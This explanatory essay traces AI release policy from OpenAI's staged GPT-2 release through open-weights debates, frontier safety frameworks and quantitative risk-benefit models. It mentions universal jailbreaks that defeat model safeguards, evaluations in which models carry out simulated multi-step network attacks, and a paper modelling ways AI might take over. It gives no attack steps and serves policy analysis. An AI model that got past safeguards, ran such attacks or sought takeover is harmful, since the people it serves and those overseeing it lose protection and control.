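OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups had the skill to reproduce the model, but argued that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI turned the delay into a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, and meanwhile share the bigger models privately with selected researchers.

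| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Main reason for releasing this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment while the stronger versions stayed private |
| May | 355 million | 23% | It was much less open to misuse than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI had found beneficial uses and no malicious ones |
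| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It was only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and researchers could use it to study detection |

(OpenAI originally gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help that took, and how soon other groups would publish something similar. It also looked for evidence of actual use, consulted outside experts, and considered the demand for beneficial uses. This was a qualitative benefit-risk test, in which OpenAI gave the factors no weights and did not specify which combination of them would stop the next release.

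In August 2019, OpenAI came closer to a rule for releasing GPT-2. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It still did not define how much misuse would be enough to do so.

### What OpenAI learned between stages

Four universities and research centres studied the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for social biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from versions retrained on a particular subject.

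In early research at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a disinformation team would, so the result measured the model together with a human editor. OpenAI said that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in the same announcement.

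Researchers at Cornell later asked people to score the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI looked for signs that anyone was misusing GPT-2 in practice, and found people discussing spam and phishing but no working code, instructions or actual cases. That evidence was weaker than it sounds because people who download a model run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every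 threat.

OpenAI also trained a program to recognise GPT-2's writing. It caught about 95% of the text from the full model, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Because people write most text, even a low error rate can flag more human writing than machine writing. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be human. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

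### Why critics thought the delay useless

The most damaging criticism came from people who built the model themselves. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model built by other researchers, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried, and they put it online for anyone to download while OpenAI was still withholding its own. After that, OpenAI's delay could prevent very little, because publishing a second model of the same quality added almost no risk.

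The delay may have achieved more in its first six months, when other groups able to build such a model also chose not to publish one. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. The makers of Grover and the software company Hugging Face held back their largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

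Cohen also argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like it were the best tools for detecting the text they generated (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2019). OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in November, when it said it was publishing the full model to help with detection.

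Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, objected on different grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about them does not protect anyone, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered, whereas people today know about Photoshop. Zhang concluded that wide access to GPT-2 would make people harder to fool, and that secrecy would damage a research culture in which scientists check and extend each other's work. If OpenAI thought the model was dangerous, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

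An opposing article in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision. It argued that Photoshop was a poor comparison because fake material had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also depends on scepticism being harmless. A public that doubts every text may be harder to deceive, but it will also doubt true reports.

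Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model that was so easy to copy, but that it might give later projects an option they would not otherwise have considered. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover, praised the gradual approach but questioned the publicity around it.

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2024) found that every misuse on the original list had happened, but mostly through much better models that appeared years later. The list had missed the most disruptive use so far, which was mass-producing poor-quality text to earn money online. OpenAI had imagined attackers with skills like its own, but misuse spread when somebody built a simple interface that anyone could use.

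Clark also suspected that the delay had backfired, because researchers who saw OpenAI break a norm built their own versions partly to prove it wrong. An ordinary release might have led to fewer copies. Nobody can check this, though the full title of the Brown post, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, fits his account. His point about falling costs is easier to verify. Training a model like GPT-2 cost roughly $50,000 in 2019 and, by his rough estimate, $250 five years later, a 200-fold drop. A lab can't control a technology for long by withholding its own copy when making another becomes that much cheaper.

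Developers rarely withheld models in the years after GPT-2. Instead, they moved to testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a programming interface (API), which let customers send text to the model and receive its answers without holding a copy. The company could therefore watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Developers returned to withholding models in 2026, when they had much stronger evidence of what their models could do.

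### A scale of release options

By 2023 developers had options between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, arranged the full range on a scale of six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What people outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except read what the developer publishes about the model |
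| Gradual or staged | Use weaker versions first, or wait while a small group tries the model |
| Hosted | Use the model on the developer's own website or app |
| Cloud-based or API | Build their own software on the model while the developer keeps it |
| Downloadable | Run a copy on their own computers and change it |
| Fully open | Also examine the other parts needed to rebuild it, such as the code and training data |

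The scale describes a trade-off between reducing risk and sharing power. A developer that keeps a model closed can prevent more misuse, but it also decides alone who benefits, and outsiders cannot check its claims. A more open release gives others a say in who benefits and lets them check those claims, but the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman found that large companies tended to keep their most powerful systems closed, while groups founded on principles of openness published theirs.

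A model that fails a benefit-risk test for download may still pass one for an API. A company can close a website or revoke an API key, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so the move to downloadable access is the only one on the scale that it can never undo. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a route to one of the other levels, as with GPT-2, which was released in stages until it was downloadable.

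Solaiman's levels describe access but don't measure how much risk it adds. Others later proposed ways to measure that risk. In 2026, for example, Anterola and colleagues suggested exposure multipliers for API access and open weights.

### Open weights and marginal risk

Most of the argument concerned downloadable models. Meta and other companies began publishing the weights of language models far stronger than GPT-2, and critics warned that criminals could strip out the safeguards and use the models without supervision. Supporters replied that open weights let researchers inspect a model, small firms build on it, and hospitals or banks use it without sending private data to another company. Both sides could be right, which left open how much extra harm these models caused.

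Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for estimating the risk that open models add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst first defines the threat, including who would attack and how, and then describes the risk and defences that already exist without open models. Finally, the analyst estimates the added risk and how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

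In phishing, criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. An open model can write a convincing message, but so can a criminal, and email filters, browser warnings and operating system protections work in much the same way whoever wrote the message. The marginal risk is therefore the damage from any additional messages that get past those defences, which may be much smaller than the total damage from phishing.

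Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to earlier studies of misuse and found most of them incomplete. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, showed that a model would provide dangerous information but did not check whether a web search would have provided it too. The added risk seemed clearer for some other harms, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators had made these images much easier to produce, and existing defences did little to stop them. For many other threats, the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk or to show that it was small.

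The US government reached a similar position. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published the study in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but did not rule out later ones.

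NTIA instead recommended that the government monitor open models by collecting evidence about what they can do and how people use them, and comparing it with risk indicators chosen in advance. The government would keep the ability to restrict weights if the danger grew. The agency thought that restricting them too early would concentrate the market in a few companies and hold back research, including safety research. Clark had come to a similar view. The only recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement that he still held with confidence was that governments should track the abilities and effects of AI systems.

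Monitoring has a weakness when the weights are public, because if evidence of danger appears after a release, a restriction can stop only the next model. The policy makes sense if abilities grow gradually enough that people can foresee the next generation's dangers from the current one, or if each new model adds too little to matter.

But small additions can add up to a large risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". The GPT-2 scores show how this could happen within a single company. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter version and found a gain in credibility of 0.19 points. The smaller version could serve as the baseline only because OpenAI had published it three months earlier. Measured against the 355-million-parameter version, the same full model's gain was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline alongside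 the moving one, so that reviewers see both the latest increase and the total.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to NTIA's policy, and that July his administration's AI action plan encouraged open models outright. But developers still use the idea of marginal risk in their own policies to justify releases when competitors have similar systems.

### If-then rules replace weighing

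While governments debated open weights, the companies with the strongest closed models began to write rules for themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed the general form of these rules in 2023. A developer would name a dangerous ability, test for it, and commit in advance to having a safeguard in place once the ability appears. Policy writers call this an if-then commitment.

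Three companies published the first well-known frameworks within nine months.

| First version | Dangerous abilities covered | How often to test | What happened at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Help with catastrophic misuse, and early signs of acting autonomously | After every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | Anthropic would pause training or delay release until it had the safeguards for that level |
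| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023, beta version) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | After every twofold increase | OpenAI would release only models graded "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those graded "high" or lower |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks, automated AI research | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of further improvement | Google DeepMind would draw up a plan for securing the model and limiting its use |

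Effective computing power is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The companies tied their tests to it because models tend to become more capable as it grows, so a large increase is a reason to test again.

The rules differed in what they left to judgement. OpenAI graded a model with its safeguards on, so its rule came closest to a limit on residual risk, though the grades described abilities and included no probabilities. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and specified the protections that each level required. Google DeepMind gave itself the most freedom because it promised to respond but left many details of the response to be decided later. It also set lower "early warning" thresholds, which a model was meant to reach before it became dangerous. In March 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview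 model reached the early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Google reported that it was speeding up work on safeguards because a revised version might reach the full threshold within months.

All three companies have since replaced these first versions, some of them several times.

### One biological threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version of the 2023 document, contains a threshold called CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

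Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. A model qualifies if effective computing power has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques have accumulated. Otherwise Anthropic does no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy asks for it.

Anthropic runs a comprehensive assessment of any notably more capable model. It can keep the lighter safeguards only if it shows that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements that people outside the company might later make. Otherwise, including when the tests are inconclusive, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

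Crossing the threshold triggers two sets of safeguards, which Anthropic calls the ASL-3 standards. One covers use of the model and must withstand persistent attempts to get help with weapons. The other protects the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic can release the model if it finds that its safeguards meet these standards and that the model has not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

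The rule had its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's testers found "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required the same response in either case. Anthropic added protections against theft and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many different questions, and released the model on 22 May.

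In this sequence, Anthropic had to assess what Claude Opus 4 could do and then whether its safeguards worked. It did not have to estimate how many people might try to build a weapon, how many would succeed, how many could die, or what the model was worth to anyone.

### Why benefits dropped out of the rule

Anthropic said it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing advanced models when it set its standards, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for any risk threshold. It did not weigh them again when applying those standards to a particular model. A model that might speed up cancer research and one that only wrote better advertisements would therefore face the same safeguards if both could help someone make a weapon.

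A rule fixed in advance is also harder to bend. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent a great deal of money on it and a competitor may be about to launch, so staff weighing the benefits then would be under pressure to find many.

The kind of safeguard developers used also made weighing benefits against risks seem less necessary. A filter that blocks questions about making viruses more dangerous leaves almost all of a model's uses intact, so a developer with a good filter can reduce the harm and keep most of the benefit. It would have to choose between them only if the safeguards failed or cost too much. OpenAI did not have this option with GPT-2 in 2019, because it had no reliable way to block only the harmful uses of a model that people could download.

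Anthropic still considered benefits in its policy where a dangerous ability could also help defenders. It saw no clear reason to expect defences against biological weapons to improve enough to offset the increase in people able to attack. It set no fixed threshold for cyberattacks, partly because defenders might use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, but it promised to keep assessing the risk. Zhang had separated destructive technologies from deceptive ones in 2019 for a similar reason, because the case for restriction depends on whether wider access helps the victims as well as the attackers.

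Leaving benefits out of the test can make it too lax or too strict. Below the threshold, a developer can release a model with moderate risk and little value, because it does not have to show that the model does any good. Above the threshold, a model without adequate safeguards must wait even if the delay leads to deaths, a possibility that Kalra and Groves took seriously for driverless cars. The first frameworks also covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic dealt with misinformation, fraud and harassment, the harms that had worried OpenAI in 2019, through a separate policy on how customers may use its products.

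### The UK paper and the Seoul commitments

Governments encouraged these rules before they had any of their own. In October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which set out nine practices for companies building the most advanced models to consider. The first was "responsible capability scaling". Companies would assess risks before developing and releasing a model, set thresholds for the risk they would accept, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and then assess the risk that remained. They would also prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

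The UK government wanted thresholds precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It suggested setting some thresholds low to leave a margin for error. It recognised that tests were still too crude to detect every danger, and advised companies to consider forecasts and unexpected results as well.

The government listed a model's potential benefits among the factors a risk assessment should take into account, but the thresholds themselves were limits on risk. None of it was compulsory. The government described the paper as a reference for companies writing their own policies and said it was not recommending any particular combination of practices.

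At the second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so.

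In the Seoul text, companies promised to set risk thresholds, points beyond which no benefit would justify a release. Most set capability thresholds instead. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where it thought this appropriate. Nobody had the power to reject a threshold as too loose or to punish a company that ignored one. Some governments, beginning with the European Union, have since added legal duties to these voluntary promises.

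### The case for early, imperfect rules

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that companies were right to publish their first frameworks, though he conceded most of what critics said about them (Karnofsky, 2024, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*). The commitments were often vague, came with little justification, and carried labels such as "preliminary". Google DeepMind had called its own framework exploratory and expected it to change significantly.

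Karnofsky compared AI with older industries whose methods people wanted to copy. A nuclear regulator assesses a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and a drug trial measures health effects that researchers choose in advance. AI could cause many kinds of harm, and the most serious would come from systems that do not exist yet, so there are no past cases to count. Good answers about these risks may not be available until dangerous systems exist. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and Karnofsky thought it unrealistic either to halt AI for that long or to leave it without rules until the research was finished.

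Karnofsky proposed instead that companies treat a safety policy like a software product, publishing an early version, noticing where it fails, and improving it quickly. He thought critics should complain less about a lack of rigour and more about companies that seldom revise their frameworks or never settle the open questions in them.

One weakness of the comparison with software is that users report a faulty app within hours and the company can fix it, whereas a threshold that is set too high may draw no complaints until someone causes a disaster. Developers can still learn from tests, attempted misuse and smaller incidents, but the approach works least well for the rare catastrophes that the frameworks are meant to prevent.

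Vague wording also makes a commitment hard to enforce. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help" someone with a "basic" background. Two specialists could disagree about whether the same test results meet that description, which fails the standard that the UK government had proposed. The company settles the disagreement itself. Newman and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Berkeley recommendations for intolerable-risk thresholds, regarded this as the central fault. They pointed out that food and medicine regulators do not let manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety. Frameworks also differed in scope and in how they classified risks, so outsiders could not easily tell which company's threshold was stricter. Newman and colleagues wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

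Karnofsky's approach relies on revisions that improve the rules, but a company under commercial pressure can also revise them to make them easier to meet. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months to catch improvements made after training, and the version that took effect in October 2024 extended the interval to six months. That may have been a sensible response to experience, since comprehensive tests take time, but outsiders had no say in it. The version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 was eight days old. In 2026 the company rewrote the policy again and brought back a written comparison of risks and benefits.

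## 2023 to 2026: attempts to put benefits and catastrophic harms on one scale

With a capability threshold, a developer knows when to add safeguards, but not how much harm to accept in return for a model's benefits. From 2023, economists and risk specialists tried to quantify that tradeoff. Some proposed a fixed limit on risk and took benefits into account when choosing it, while others weighed economic growth against human extinction in one equation. Both approaches depend on estimates of how much good and harm a model does, but researchers have measured only small parts of either.

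### Choosing a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues described two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can apply it directly, as most hazardous industries do, by estimating the risk of a release and adding safeguards until the estimate is within the threshold. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, to decide in advance which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide what all power stations must install.

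Koessler and colleagues recommended the indirect use and allowed the direct use as a supplement. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they did not want the limit to settle a decision in either case. Exceeding it might require the company to run deeper tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. A company could keep a capability threshold that seemed to allow too much risk if the capability had substantial benefits or the estimate looked unreliable. This flexibility is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a fixed limit is supposed to remove.

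They still saw several advantages in having a limit. A limit refers to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may refer to an ability that turns out to be harmless. A company that measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A limit also gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates and leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

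One objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its supplier cannot foresee all the consequences or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues replied that courts face the same problem and solve it by limiting which consequences count. For example, a threshold could cover harm to users and harm by malicious actors but not job losses caused by AI. Another objection is that people will never agree on the value of a life or on how much future generations matter. Koessler and colleagues replied that companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model.

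Regulators in other industries have set their risk limits by looking at the risks people already run (as Starr did), by copying another industry's limits, or by cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied another industry. For the death of an individual, many now use the same limit of 1 in a million per year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found range from 1 in a million per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company that copied the Swiss limit would have to make such an accident 100,000 times less likely than one that copied the British limit.

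The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US authorities set separate limits for the debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined, which is close to the sum of the separate limits. An AI company that sets separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should likewise add them up before deciding whether the total is acceptable.

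Few regulators have set a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues thought AI might need a limit set this way anyway, because there may be no existing industry with benefits comparable to AI's.

### Turning the limit into test scores

An engineer who has only a model's test results can do little with a limit such as "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, proposed a way to connect such a limit to test results. They call the limit a risk tolerance.

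Under their proposal, a company chooses a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a key control indicator, such as how often people get past the model's safeguards. It then models how an attack would unfold and asks experts to estimate the probability of each step. It uses these estimates to work out how strong the safeguards must be at a given level of skill to keep the risk within the tolerance. If it cannot make them strong enough, it must stop development until it can.

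In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must be protected against theft to a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet reliably establish such a link between scores, security and risk. Indicators such as Cybench scores also go out of date. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of the exercises, according to Anterola and colleagues, so Cybench could no longer show which of two strong models was more dangerous.

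Benefits have a limited role in this scheme. Campos and colleagues compared the risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that expects large benefits from better coding could allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks, but the total would stay the same however valuable the model was. A company that wanted a looser tolerance than other industries use would have to justify it, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

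Companies had done little to put benefits and catastrophic harms on one scale by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the policy described dangerous capabilities but set no maximum probability or severity of harm.

Researchers have made the most progress in quantifying the risk of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for getting from an attack scenario to a statement such as "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage per year". A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies these steps to nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

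Some of the estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values at random from the estimated ranges many times to produce a range for the total. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the human study covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The figures for the other eight were therefore not checked against estimates from human experts.

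Anterola and colleagues then estimated harm in dollars, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an estimate based on reported losses would start much lower.

The researchers then asked how far a developer would have to restrict a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They estimated that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. If the baseline were $100 billion, public access would still add about $13 billion. The conclusion that public access exceeds the limit therefore holds even if the baseline is far off, but it also depends on figures for attacks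 and access that the researchers chose themselves. They took the $1 billion limit from a California law that applies it to a single incident, but they applied it to a full year of attacks.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number.

### Faster growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagined a society with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the long-run US growth rate. Each year of using it also carries a small chance of killing everyone. He asked how long the society should keep the AI running.

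One more year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and adds a probability δ of extinction. Each person would then lose a life whose value per year, v(c), Jones measured in years of consumption. The society should continue while δ × v(c) is less than g, and stop when:

v(c) = g / δ

Population does not appear in the equation because everyone shares both the growth and the danger. Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on roughly $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10 and the society should start using the AI. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5 and it should never start. Jones said he had made up both risk figures, and no existing evidence could distinguish between them.

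As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises until it reaches 10 and the society stops. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

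Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%. The table shows what this means for a risk of 1% a year.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when the society stops | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
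| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The same formula gives different answers for rich and poor people. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk is 2% a year. An average American, with a v(c) of 6, should refuse the AI. Someone with half that consumption has a v(c) of 2.5, well below 5, and should accept it. Jones concluded that poorer people would generally be more willing to gamble for higher living standards.

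In a second version of the model, the society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking by comparing the total wellbeing of everyone, now and in the future, with and without AI. When γ is 2, his equation gives a total of 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, in units of a year's consumption today. The society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, which Jones calls a singularity, would raise the total only to 350, its ceiling, and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

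Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the total with 10% growth would rise to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. More money adds little to the wellbeing of people who are already comfortable, but an extra year of life directly offsets a lost one.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
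|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% in the second. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction on those terms, which is a reason to distrust the way the model adds up lives, at least over such long periods.

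Jones noted that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people consider extinction far worse. He also noted that it leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous.

Later work examined both options. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added the possibility of a pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models several ways AI might take over and how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid them. It concludes that reducing the risk is worth the money even if the risk is low, and that the world spends far too little on it.

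In Jones's first model, with γ at 1, safety spending that reduced the risk from 2% a year to 1% would change the best policy from never using the AI to using it for 40 years.

These models cover AI as a whole, and nobody can say how much of the growth or danger would come from one company's next release. So a company could not use them to approve a release, but they do show which disagreements matter most. Two people who accept the same forecasts of growth and danger can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about γ or about whether AI will extend lives.

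### What researchers have measured

Economists would ideally measure the benefit of a particular release as consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 gains $30 a month, which does not appear in the company's accounts.

Experiments usually measure narrower effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments in which an online retailer used generative AI to deal with customers. Sales rose, but the researchers cautioned that a persuasive or inaccurate AI could raise sales by misleading people, so they also checked product returns and reviews. They found no sign that customers were less satisfied. Returns fell by 3.9% where the AI wrote product descriptions and by 11.4% where it wrote marketing messages.

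This is good evidence that AI helped one business without obviously harming its customers. It cannot show how much of the gain was business taken from other shops, or how much a new model would add for a retailer that already has an older one. A release decision depends on that added benefit, which a comparison between AI and no AI will usually overstate.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people cause harm. They give some people a model and compare their results on a harmful or closely related task with those of people who don't have it. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 biology novices. Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%), so one more success among the model's users would have almost erased the difference.

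With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence either way. Even if the model had truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. Hong and colleagues also estimated that the model multiplied the success rate on a typical individual task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

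That uncertainty grows when an attack has several steps. If the same multiplier applied to each of five steps, the chance of completing all five would rise 5.4-fold on the central estimate. It would fall to about a fifth of its original level at the low end of the interval and rise more than 120-fold at the high end. A rise that large is possible only if each step seldom succeeds without help.

Tests of cyberattacks give clearer results because researchers can let the model act alone and repeat the attempt. Anterola and colleagues compiled results from a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than 2 steps on average, though it was allowed less computation than later models. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's true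 success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A real company might also notice the attack and respond.

An uplift trial with more participants would narrow the range for the people and the model it tested. The other inputs to expected harm, such as the numbers of attackers and deaths, would still have to come from expert judgement.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a release would bring $20 billion of benefit but might, within a year, contribute to a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones used, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The release breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is $20 billion divided by $10 trillion, which is 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

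Now suppose that experts put the probability somewhere between 0.001% and 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Net benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $0.1 billion | $19.9 billion | Release |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $19 billion | Release |
| 0.2% | $20 billion | 0 | Break-even |
| 1% | $100 billion | −$80 billion | Withhold |

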